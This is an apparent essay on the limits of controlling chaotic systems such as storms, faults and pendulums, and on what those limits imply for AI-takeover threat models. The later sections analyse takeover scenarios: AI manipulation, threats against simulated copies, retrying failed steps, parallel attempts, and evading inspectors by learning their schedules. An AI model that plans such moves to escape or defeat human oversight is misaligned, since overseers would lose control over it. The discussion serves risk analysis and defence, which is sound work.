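The idea is usually credited to the mathematician John von Neumann, who led an early computer project on weather forecasting. The popular version is, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces this wording to a book by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was describing from memory a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. In *Birds and Frogs*, Dyson (2009) instead recalled the remark as being about stable and unstable regions of the atmosphere. The wording is therefore Dyson's, though the idea probably came from von Neumann.

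Dyson recalled that von Neumann wanted aircraft to release smoke at the most unstable places, where it would absorb sunlight and change the temperature. Cooling the right patch of air early enough would stop a hurricane from forming, and von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s. In his own essay, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann also thought that people might one day weaken hurricanes, but he saw predicting the effects in detail as the main difficulty, so control would still depend on forecasting.

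Dyson thought the plan failed because of chaos. He argued that a small push usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable path to another that is just as unpredictable.

### Holding a chaotic system near an orbit

Dyson's objection does not apply to every chaotic system. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, started from the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These orbits are unstable, so the system never stays on one for long. Ott and colleagues worked out how to keep it there with small, well-timed nudges:

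1. Observe the system until its measurements reveal an unstable orbit worth keeping.
2. Measure how fast nearby paths leave the orbit, and how the orbit shifts after a slight change in some adjustable setting.
3. Wait for the system to pass close to the orbit by itself.
4. Change the setting just enough that the next step puts the system on a path leading back to the orbit.
5. Measure again and repeat.

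Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, demonstrate a simple version with the rule x → rx(1 − x), which is chaotic when r is 3.8. If x is exactly 14/19, or about 0.7368, it stays there. But any small deviation grows 1.8-fold at each step, so a deviation of 0.0001 reaches about 0.1 in 12 steps. To cancel a deviation δx, the controller changes r for one step by

δr ≈ 9.28 δx

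For a deviation of 0.0001, this means raising r from 3.8 to about 3.8009, which reduces the deviation to less than a thousandth of its size at the next step. In their simulation, Dubé and Després held x on five different orbits in turn, for 2,000 steps each.

This controller forecasts only one step ahead. But as long as it keeps working, anyone can predict x thousands of steps ahead, which would be impossible without control.

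The method has two main weaknesses. The smaller the permitted nudges, the closer the system must come to the orbit before control can start. In the two-variable system that Ott and colleagues tested, halving the largest nudge more than doubles the average wait. Random disturbances can also knock the system off the orbit, and the controller must then wait for it to return, so the method is useless if this happens often.

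Experimenters soon controlled a real chaotic system in this way, and Dubé and Després wrote that von Neumann's dream had become reality. That is true only of systems far simpler than the weather. The whole atmosphere would practically never come close to a chosen orbit, for the same reason that no past day's weather closely matches today's all over the world. Controlling the weather therefore requires a much broader target, such as any path on which a storm misses a city.

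### A pendulum that stays upright without sensors

Engineers can stabilise some systems without measuring them at all. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it can stay up if its pivot vibrates rapidly up and down. Krondorfer, Kainz and colleagues (2025), in *Kapitza's Pendulum as a Classical Prelude to Floquet-Magnus Theory*, analyse how this works. For small, fast vibrations, the upright position is stable if

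(Aω)² > 2gℓ

Here A is how far the pivot moves to either side of its average position, ω is its angular frequency, g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the length of the rod. A 20-centimetre rod whose pivot moves 1 centimetre each way needs about 32 vibrations a second.

The vibration alternately pushes a leaning rod towards the vertical and away from it. The rod leans slightly more during the pushes towards the vertical, which makes them slightly stronger, so the average push is towards the vertical. The designer has to know the rod's length and the laws of motion, but not which way the rod is leaning. There is no obvious way to do the same for a fault or a hurricane, because the vibration would have to be fast and strong throughout a huge volume of rock or air.

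### What feedback control requires

Without a trick like this, a controller has to keep measuring. Under the data-rate theorem, if errors grow by a factor *a* at each step, the controller must receive at least log₂ *a* bits per step on average. On the pinball table, where errors grow about fivefold per bounce, the minimum is about 2.3 bits per bounce.

To see why, suppose that small jets of air can steer the pinball, and that the controller knows the ball's position to within a range 1 millimetre wide. One bounce widens the range to 5 millimetres. A sensor that can send M different messages narrows this to one of M equal parts. Random disturbances also widen the range by 0.1 millimetres per bounce.

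| Possible messages per bounce | Bits per bounce | Range after 20 bounces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 121 mm |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3 mm, still growing |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.6 mm |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.3 mm |

With four messages, the controller soon loses the ball. Kostina, Peres and colleagues proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) that if the number of messages is the same at every step, the smallest number that works is the next whole number above *a*, which is six for the pinball. This holds even if a disturbance is occasionally very large. Their controller regularly checks whether the system is within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again.

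The proof covers linear systems, in which the growth factor is the same everywhere. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes a similar result for holding a nonlinear system near a fixed point, where the required data rate is the sum of the rates for all the unstable directions. In the earlier example of a turbulent wind, the smallest errors grow 2.7-fold every 3 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 480 bits a second for each unstable direction. If each of the smallest eddies adds one such direction, controlling all of them in a cubic kilometre of air would take more than 10²² bits a second. No sensors could supply that much, but moving a storm would not require controlling every eddy.

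Unreliable communication makes large failures more likely. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, uncertainty can accumulate when a channel sometimes garbles its messages. For many such channels, the probability of a deviation falls no faster than a power of its size, so very large deviations are much more common than under a bell curve. This is a serious drawback when control is meant to prevent rare disasters.

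The theorem of Kostina and colleagues also assumes that the controller can make corrections of any size. In practice, corrections have a maximum size, u. On the pinball table, a deviation x becomes 5x − u after one bounce with the maximum correction, so it shrinks only if x is less than u/4. A controller that can move the ball by at most 1 millimetre per bounce can't recover from a deviation of more than a quarter of a millimetre, no matter how much information or computing power it has.

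Delay has a similar effect. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use stick balancing to explain how delay, noise and instability limit control. If almost all of a stick's weight is at the top, a small lean grows 2.7-fold in about 0.32 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.14 seconds for a 20-centimetre stick. During a 0.2-second reaction time, the long stick's lean nearly doubles, while the short stick's quadruples.

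### Letting a fault slip slowly

People can influence a fault by changing the pressure of the fluid in it. The friction that holds a fault in place is roughly

τ = μ(σ − p)

where μ is the coefficient of friction, σ is the stress that clamps the two sides together and p is the fluid pressure. Injecting water raises p and weakens the fault, while pumping water out strengthens it. In principle, a controller could weaken a fault until it starts to creep and strengthen it whenever the creep becomes too fast. The fault would then release its stress without a damaging earthquake, and nobody would need to know when that earthquake would otherwise have come.

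*Controlling Anthropogenic and Natural Seismicity* (Stefanou, 2019) studies earthquake control with the simplest model of a fault, a block that a spring drags across a rough surface. *Preventing Instabilities and Inducing Controlled, Slow‐Slip in Frictionally Unstable Systems* (Stefanou and Tzortzopoulos, 2022) simulates many connected blocks and a more realistic fault. In these simulations, a controller prevents sudden slips and moves the system slowly to a state with less stored energy, without exact knowledge of its friction.

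The connected blocks are chaotic and show self-organised criticality, the property that led Geller and colleagues to call earthquakes unpredictable. But a controller that can stop every slip while it is small doesn't need to predict which would grow. Stefanou and Tzortzopoulos accept that the method needs further development before practical use.

The laboratory evidence is more limited. *Paper Towel as a Surrogate Geomaterial for Simulating Natural and Anthropogenic Earthquakes* describes an experiment that used absorbent paper to represent a fault. Researchers attached a sheet to a spring and pulled until the paper failed suddenly, releasing the energy in the spring. Water weakens the paper much as injected fluid weakens a fault, so they then divided a sheet into five strips that they could wet separately. Each wetting caused a small tremor and released some of the energy. But Stefanou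 warns in Physics World's *Earthquake intensities could be reduced by injecting fluids soggy paper experiment reveals* that "without precise knowledge of the fault properties, we risk destabilizing the system". Aoude, Stefanou and colleagues have since built an artificial fault surrounded by gel to test such control methods.

Feedback has also worked on real rock. In *Loading of a porous rock with constant micro seismic event rate* (2025), researchers squeezed a rock sample, listened for tiny cracks, and continually adjusted the load to keep the rate of cracking constant. This slowed the deformation and suppressed events of all sizes, including the largest. The researchers think the same approach could help operators who inject fluid underground, if similar processes matter at larger scales. It is less relevant to natural faults, because nobody can reduce the load from moving tectonic plates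 the way the machine reduced the load on the sample.

Cappa and colleagues (2019) injected fluid into a natural fault, measured its slip with a borehole sensor, and tested samples of the fault in the laboratory. According to one later model of the field data, the slip had spread beyond the pressurised zone and might have become a runaway earthquake if the injection had continued. If it had, the operator could no longer have controlled the slip.

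Speed is an even greater problem. Fluid pressure takes roughly L²/D to spread a distance L through rock, where D, the rock's hydraulic diffusivity, might be 1 square metre per second if the rock is fairly permeable. At that rate, pressure would take about 12 days to travel one kilometre and three years to travel ten, while a rupture covers a kilometre in about a third of a second. Injection therefore can't stop an earthquake that is already spreading, so the controller has to keep the fault from reaching that stage.

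The controller also has to release a great deal of stress. About 30,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 would release as much energy as one of magnitude 7. On a fault that produces a magnitude 7 earthquake every 200 years, the controller would have to trigger about three of these smaller earthquakes a week, spread evenly over the whole fault. Slow slip would avoid the shaking, but the controller would still need wells along tens of kilometres of fault, many of them deeper than almost any existing borehole. A superintelligence might make drilling much cheaper, but if it misjudged the stress on a fault already close to failure, it could cause the earthquake it was trying to prevent.

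### Managing earthquakes that people cause

Most field experience with earthquake control comes from earthquakes caused by injecting fluid underground, which people can reduce by injecting less. In the early 1970s, researchers raised and lowered the fluid pressure in the Rangely oil field in Colorado. Small earthquakes became rare when the pressure fell below a certain level and returned when it rose again. This was direct evidence that people could control the earthquake rate, though not that they could safely release the stress on a large fault.

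Stopping an injection doesn't always stop the earthquakes, because the pressure that causes them may still be spreading underground. Near Denver, the largest ones came in 1967, more than a year after the injection of waste fluid ended. Many projects now use "traffic light" rules, under which operators slow down or stop if earthquakes exceed set magnitudes, but that may be too late to prevent the next earthquake. At Basel in Switzerland in 2006, operators stopped a geothermal injection, and an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 followed within hours. At Pohang in South Korea, a damaging earthquake of about magnitude 5.5 struck in 2017, about two months after the last injection.

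Operators therefore still need a forecast of what their injections will do. MIT News reported in 2021 that a new management method had reduced the number of earthquakes in an active oil field. This is the strongest recent field evidence, but it comes from one site.

Other researchers have built the injection rate into earthquake models. For the Geysers, a geothermal field in California, *A Stochastic Model for Induced Seismicity at the Geothermal Systems* (2024) replaces the constant background rate of ETAS with one that depends on past injections. Operators choose how much to inject, so they can partly control a quantity that forecasters normally take as given. Randomness and unknown rock structure still limit what such models can do. *Mitigation and optimization of induced seismicity using physics-based forecasting* (2024) calculates injection limits for the Raton Basin, on the border of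 Colorado and New Mexico. The limits keep stress below the levels at which earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more had occurred there. The calculation was retrospective, so it doesn't show that the limits would have prevented those earthquakes.

Automatic controllers have so far been tested mostly in simulations. Gutiérrez-Oribio and Stefanou (2024), in *Insights of using control theory for minimizing induced seismicity in underground reservoirs*, simulated a simplified geothermal reservoir in which the controller had to meet changing energy demand while keeping earthquakes under control. Gutiérrez-Oribio, Stathas and Stefanou (2024) proposed reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, for more complex reservoirs. Kim, Gutierrez-Oribio and colleagues (2026), in *Single-well based control and optimization of hydraulic stimulation and induced seismicity*, modelled the Otaniemi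 geothermal project in Finland. Their controller aims for a chosen pressure and a chosen probability of an earthquake large enough to halt the project, so it needs a forecast of that probability but not a prediction of individual earthquakes.

### Steering simulated weather

The best-known attempt to control hurricanes was Project Stormfury, in which American researchers seeded them with silver iodide dropped from aircraft. Winds sometimes weakened afterwards, but researchers later saw unseeded hurricanes weaken in the same way. They could not tell whether seeding had changed a storm because they had no good forecast of what it would have done otherwise.

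Interest in weather control has revived in Japan, where a government programme aims to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050. Much of the recent work uses control simulation experiments, which Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced in 2022. In these experiments, one simulation stands in for the real atmosphere, and the controller must base its nudges on its own forecasts, with only imperfect observations of that simulation. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) points out that earlier studies had avoided this difficulty by treating a single long simulation as the truth, even beyond the limit of predictability.

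The path of Lorenz's three-variable convection model circles in one of two wings and switches between them unpredictably. Miyoshi and Sun aimed to keep it in one wing. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (Sawada, 2024) explains that their controller runs many forecasts from slightly different starting states. Some forecasts must switch wings and others must stay for the controller to find a small nudge towards the ones that stay. Sawada's own method combines estimating the state with choosing the nudge. According to the references in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024), other researchers have found ways to use fewer nudges and have applied the approach to extreme events in the larger Lorenz 96 model.

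These experiments all used toy models. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* was the first to apply Sawada's method to a simulated tropical cyclone. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) searched for interventions that would reduce rainfall in a simulation based on real atmospheric conditions. Some of the stronger interventions were physically inconsistent and made the simulation fail. None of this work has shown that anyone can steer a real storm.

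*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) tests interventions in an AI weather model because physics-based simulations are slow and require a lot of computing power. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that some AI models misrepresent how small disturbances grow. An intervention that works in such a model may therefore fail in the real atmosphere, even if the model's ordinary forecasts are excellent.

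Small nudges can steer a chaotic system usefully only if the controller knows its present state very well. Suppose that differences in a storm's position double every day, and that forecasters' uncertainty about the starting state is equivalent to 10 kilometres. After five days, that uncertainty grows to 320 kilometres, while a nudge equivalent to 1 kilometre moves the storm by only 32 kilometres. The nudge would slightly change the odds that the storm hits a city, but nobody could rely on it to protect the city. If measurements reduced the initial uncertainty to 1 kilometre, the uncertainty after five days would also be 32 kilometres, as large as the nudge's effect. Better measurements therefore improve control as well as forecasts. The controller can also keep measuring and nudging as the storm approaches.

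The longer one waits, the easier the storm's path is to predict, but the stronger the intervention needed to change it. A mature hurricane releases heat at well over 100 times the rate at which the world generates electricity, so overpowering one at the last moment is unrealistic. Even a superintelligence would have to act early, with equipment that could change the wind, heat or moisture over a large enough area.

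A successful intervention would also have side effects. Von Neumann warned in 1955 that measures in one region could critically affect another region a quarter of the way around the globe. Diverting a hurricane would eventually change the weather everywhere, including which later storms form and where they go. Beyond the forecast horizon, the controller could not know whether it had made those storms better or worse. The controller could try to control them too, but each correction would have further effects, so it would have to manage the atmosphere indefinitely.

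## What the limits imply for threat models that assume a near-omniscient planner

In some stories about AI taking over the world, the AI acts once and already knows how the resulting events will end. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI shut in a box says something to a person, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone.

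AI Impacts calls it ridiculous to rely on a plan that requires predicting a long chain of events, because the outcome will depend on a chaotic system somewhere along the chain. That is surely right, since even a pinball's path becomes unpredictable after a dozen or so bounces, and errors have far more chances to grow in a chain of conversations that ends in a factory. But AI Impacts adds that few people base their concerns about AI on such plans.

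### Who assumes such foresight

The best-known accounts of AI takeover assume a planner that is much better than people, which is a weaker assumption than near-omniscience. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as writers who describe how an AI might rapidly gain a dominant position over humanity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists several "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop, including hacking, technology research, social manipulation and strategizing. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, describe strategizing as the ability to make long-term plans to achieve distant goals. Strategizing depends on foresight more than the other superpowers do, but a planner could be very good at it without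 foreseeing everything.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compare a superintelligence to a chess program. Someone who plays a strong program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison requires only that the AI plan better than its opponents. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies mostly on huge numbers of fast AIs that automate AI research.

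Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also emphasizes speed and numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, through software, cyber operations, new physical technologies, relationships and statecraft. None of these methods requires knowing what will happen years ahead.

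So an argument that nobody can foresee everything doesn't refute any of these accounts. The limits matter for the narrower claim that a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning over long periods.

### The case that better planning runs out

Heninger and Johnson argue that people can be close to the best possible performance at a task either because it is so easy that we already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no intelligence can do it well. AI Impacts gives pinball as an example of a task that is too hard, and chess as a game between the two extremes, where people were clearly far from the best possible play. If a plan depends on a chaotic system, more intelligence won't provide the predictions the plan needs.

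The most ambitious application of these limits is to the human brain. Small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that errors typically grow 2.7-fold in less than a second. A simulated brain would therefore soon diverge from the original, however accurate the copy. This undermines threat models in which an AI manipulates someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of them and sending the one that works.

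However, chaos in neurons doesn't make all behaviour unpredictable. If someone asks you your name, you will almost certainly give the same answer whatever your individual neurons do. Heninger and Johnson accept that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether its chaos amplifies atomic uncertainty up to the level of behaviour. Persuasion also works without a model of any particular brain. A message that persuades one person in 1,000 would persuade about 1,000 of a million recipients, even if nobody can predict which ones. AI Impacts suggests a more direct check, looking at how thoroughly people have managed to brainwash each other, but it had not done this.

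The list also includes a threat in which a superintelligence simulates many copies of a person and promises to torture them unless the person obeys. The person is supposed to give in because they might be one of the copies. AI Impacts doubts that the copies could be good enough. Chaos does prevent a copy from continuing to make the same choices as the original, but the threat only requires that the copies be unable to tell that they are copies, and chaos does not prevent that.

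Heninger and Johnson also suggested that chaos could make AI harder to build by making it harder to copy a brain in software. This matters much less now that AI has advanced so far without copying a brain.

### An AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to organisations. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including engineering and hacking, where others can judge each piece of work on its own merits. But they think extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. A sophisticated model can forecast the near future much better than a simple one, but both do only about as well as a rule of thumb when forecasting the distant future.

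Barak and Edelman imagine a company run by a person with AI engineers and advisers, competing with a company run entirely by AI. The human chief executive can ask for advice and the reason for it, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that pays off only after a long sequence of moves. Barak and Edelman think such strategies rarely work in the real world because too many unexpected things happen. They conclude that a malicious AI with long-term goals would have no insurmountable advantage over people helped by AIs with short-term goals.

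Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Members of parliament averaged 6.4 and mayors 6.2. They take this to mean that intelligence matters less in jobs that require longer-range decisions.

The data support this only weakly. AI Impacts points out that the scores would look the same if leaders also needed something else, such as charisma, and few people had both. Among chief executives, the scores rise with company size, from 5.8 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 at those with at least 250. Running a large company presumably involves longer plans and more people, so Barak and Edelman's account might lead us to expect the opposite. All these averages lie within about one standard deviation of each other, so we can learn very little from them about a mind far outside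 the human range.

A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI would need only one long strategy that works, so showing that most of them fail isn't enough. Another reader pointed out that science also needs long plans. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined how someone might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

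Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train AI for long tasks. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance that a learner reaches the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Part of this doubt is now out of date. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code, and that AI systems stay coherent for longer as they improve. But writing software provides frequent feedback, so this progress may not extend to tasks that provide very little, such as a ten-year business strategy.

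### Diminishing returns and small advantages

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues in economic terms that extra intelligence helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five bottlenecks: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent complexity of some systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He writes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

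Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around most of these bottlenecks in the long run. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. A superintelligence could not deduce the missing data, but it could help build a bigger particle accelerator sooner. It could similarly speed up work on the deep sensors that might show whether earthquakes have precursors. Amodei accepts most of the limits that Heninger and Johnson describe and still considers powerful AI a serious danger, so the two views are compatible.

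Diminishing returns can also coexist with a decisive advantage. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a test in which the chess program Stockfish looked for the best move in 100 unfinished games, examining more and more possible positions. It was no more likely to find one of the best moves with about a billion positions than with about eight million. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

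The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at planning. But it estimates that a chess player who makes a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games. Small improvements in decisions can therefore produce much larger differences in results. The paper also gives the example of a machine that could dominate trading if it could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

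### Would the argument also rule out human success?

Critics of the chaos argument point out that people have built cities, eradicated smallpox and travelled to the Moon despite unpredictable weather. The argument says that a superintelligence could not carry out ambitious plans because plans require prediction, chaotic systems are common, and nobody can predict them for long. If this reasoning were correct, it would rule out ambitious plans by people too.

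This reply answers the claim that chaos makes ambitious plans impossible, but it doesn't answer Barak and Edelman. They accept that people carry out long plans and argue only that greater intelligence adds little to them. To rebut that, critics have to show that people have left much of the world's predictable structure unused.

How much predictive structure remains to be found varies by field. Machine-learning systems recently found many patterns that earlier short-range weather forecasts had not used, while the gains from existing earthquake catalogues have so far been modest. We can't infer from either how much remains to be found in politics, business or war. But anyone who thinks almost nothing remains must also explain why human progress, which depends on finding such structure, should stop at about its present level.

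### How close people are to the limit

Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. Its best participants, the superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead.

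If chaotic growth of errors had limited the ordinary participants, tripling their forecast horizon would have been extremely hard, because the horizon formula requires cubing the precision. Someone whose initial error was 1% of the tolerable error would have had to reduce it to a millionth of the tolerable error. The superforecasters did not have measurements 10,000 times better than everyone else's, so the ordinary participants were probably limited by their own mistakes rather than by chaos.

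Sotala gives a plausible reason why an AI could do better still. People's mental simulations seem to handle only about three causes and six steps at a time. Superforecasters consider more possibilities, but often combine them intuitively. An AI could keep thousands of variables in an explicit model, investigate several explanations at once and correct the model when it was wrong.

Sotala's evidence shows that most people are some way from the limit of what can be forecast, but superforecasters could still be close to it. The evidence also covers only questions with answers within about a year. In an earlier study that he cites, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. That might be because accurate long-term forecasts are impossible, or because the experts rarely found out whether they had been right.

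The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many fields have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the world, and that human performance is already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

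The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), replies that people have previously mistaken the limits of their own abilities for limits on what can be predicted. Methods for predicting protein structures had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a fair warning against inferring a limit from a lack of progress. But a protein usually folds into much the same shape every time, while an election happens only once and voters can change their minds.

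### Forecasting contests between AI and people

ForecastBench lets us test part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction by comparing AI models with people on questions whose answers aren't yet known. The questions come from prediction markets and from databases of conflicts, share prices and economic statistics, according to Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best AI model's error score was about 25% higher than the superforecasters', and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

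AI caught up with superforecasters slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the differences between several AI systems and the superforecasters were too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the AIs were competing against a fixed score rather than people who could also have improved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

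oliviahelens considers Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction already on its way to being disproved. It isn't yet, because they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and so far it has only drawn level. A team of the best forecasters is also a harder opponent than the median superforecaster. If AI stays at this level for several years, their case will look much stronger.

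Some evidence already suggests that human forecasts can be improved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus of prediction markets, but averaging the two gave better results than the consensus alone. If the markets had already been as accurate as possible, no such combination could have improved on them over the long run.

It is harder to say how much room for improvement remains. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) estimates it by analogy. Suppose a prediction market puts an event at 50% and the event then happens. If AI improves on the best human forecasters by as much as earlier advances improved on what came before them, it would on average have given the event 54% to 56%. If forecasting has as much room for improvement as chess turned out to have, AI would on average have given it 62%. These are rough guesses, and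 the essay's author thinks it more likely than not that AI will end up far ahead of people.

Even 62% accuracy would not make long, detailed plans feasible, but it would be decisive across many separate bets. Suppose an AI correctly calls 62% of events that look like coin tosses to everyone else. If its plan depends on calling 20 of them in advance, it will get them all right about once in 14,000 tries. If it places 101 separate bets instead, it has a more than 99% chance of winning most of them. Sotala cites psychologists who describe poker and warfare as similarly uncertain but still rewarding for the more skilful side.

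The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. oliviahelens cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, with personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But changing one's mind in a debate has few consequences, so the study doesn't test whether AI can persuade people to harm themselves. The essay also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases show that such conversations can be dangerous, but not that an AI could reliably get a chosen person to take a specific action.

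### Twenty steps, with and without a second try

Other critics reply that a capable agent doesn't need to forecast everything its plans depend on. Farmers cope with unpredictable rain by irrigating, and homeowners by building roofs. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after 12 bounces, but tries to keep it away from the most chaotic parts of the table. AI Impacts also makes this point, and adds that faster reactions would help an AI at pinball even though better planning would not.

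Broad goals require much less foresight than narrow ones because an AI can pursue them in ways that don't rely on unpredictable systems. An AI seeking more money or computing power can choose among thousands of methods and reject those that depend on the weather. If its goal is for a particular storm to strike on a particular day, it cannot avoid the atmosphere's unpredictability.

When a plan can't avoid uncertainty, the AI can react to events. Sotala cites *Superforecasting*, which acknowledges that it has no evidence that anyone could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001. But after the attacks, good forecasters could have estimated whether the United States would threaten Afghanistan and whether the Taliban would give in.

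The benefit of reacting can be very large. Suppose that a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time. If the planner fixes every step in advance and corrects nothing, the whole plan works with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. Now suppose that the planner notices when a step fails and can try it once more, again with a 90% chance. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens 1% of the time, and the plan works with probability

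(1 − 0.1²)²⁰ = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. To do as well without any second tries, the planner would have to get each step right 99% of the time, which means making a tenth as many mistakes. One retry per step is worth as much as that improvement in foresight, and it costs only about two extra attempts over the whole plan.

A planner that reacts can also postpone its decisions. If it chooses the fifteenth step after seeing the result of the fourteenth, it has to forecast only one step ahead, whereas if it chooses every step at the start, its forecast for the fifteenth has to allow for everything that could happen in the first fourteen.

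The calculation assumes that a failure does the planner no lasting harm, but in a conflict, a failed attempt may reveal the plan to people who can stop it. The table shows how much this matters.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the whole plan | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 100% | 12% |

Retries also help less when failures have a common cause. If half of the failures come from a mistaken belief that would spoil the second attempt as well, the chance of success again falls to 32%. The planner also has to notice that a step has failed before it can retry, and a plan to change public opinion over ten years may give no clear sign of failure until it is too late to try again.

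### Which threats depend on foresight

These replies work better for some threats than for others. The table sorts threats by what gives the AI its advantage. A real scenario could combine several of these types of threat.

| Source of the AI's advantage | Foresight required | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| One long plan fixed in advance | Particular events and people's reactions, months or years ahead | Weakened severely, and ruled out wherever the plan depends on events beyond a forecast horizon |
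| Repeated short plans with feedback | The likely result of the next step | Weakened only where failures are hidden, irreversible or alert others |
| Speed or numbers | No more than human opponents have | Almost unaffected |
| Skill in digital or formal domains | How software or mathematics behaves | Unaffected by chaos, though some problems may take too much computation |
| New technology that needs physical experiments | Which experiments are worth trying | Slowed by the time that experiments take, but not prevented |

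The story about the tone of voice and the inscrutable strategy of Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive both belong in the first row of the table. The limits on prediction are a good reason to give such scenarios very little weight, but they don't justify less concern about the other rows, which include most of what Amodei and the other writers on takeover describe.

Even a plan that would probably fail once can succeed if enough groups try it. If ten groups of AIs each try a different version of the 20-step plan without corrections, at least one succeeds about 73% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent, so one group's failure doesn't alert anyone and the groups don't share a flaw. Copies of a single AI might well make the same mistakes.

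Digital work is largely free of the problem that makes pinball hard to predict. A program normally gives the same output from the same starting state, and an AI can test an idea on a copy of the software before using it. Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could return to the same position repeatedly and try different moves. Nobody can replay a stock market or an election this way. But real computer networks include people and equipment the AI doesn't know about, so tests on a copy may still be misleading.

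The limit on how fast an AI could develop new technology depends on how much of the work is waiting. If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of experiments that nobody can speed up, an AI that thinks almost instantly could finish it in about two years. If the experiments take eight years, the AI would still need about eight. Amodei believes that the most important biological discoveries depend more on ideas than on waiting. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster; the same would apply to dangerous discoveries.

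### Whether defenders face the same limits

The physical limits on forecasting apply to both attackers and defenders. If a superintelligence can't predict which way a storm will turn a month from now, neither can the people and AIs trying to stop the superintelligence. But attackers and defenders need to predict different things.

Defenders may be able to disrupt an AI's plan without foreseeing it. In the retry example, the plan's chance of success fell from 82% to 32% when half of all failed attempts led to its discovery. The defenders only had to recognise a failure and respond quickly.

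Defenders can also make themselves unpredictable. Suppose inspectors have an independent 10% chance of visiting a site each day, determined by a random physical process that the AI can't observe. A secret project that takes 20 days has only a 12% chance of avoiding a visit, however intelligent the planner is. This protection disappears if the AI learns the schedule in advance or can hide the project during a visit.

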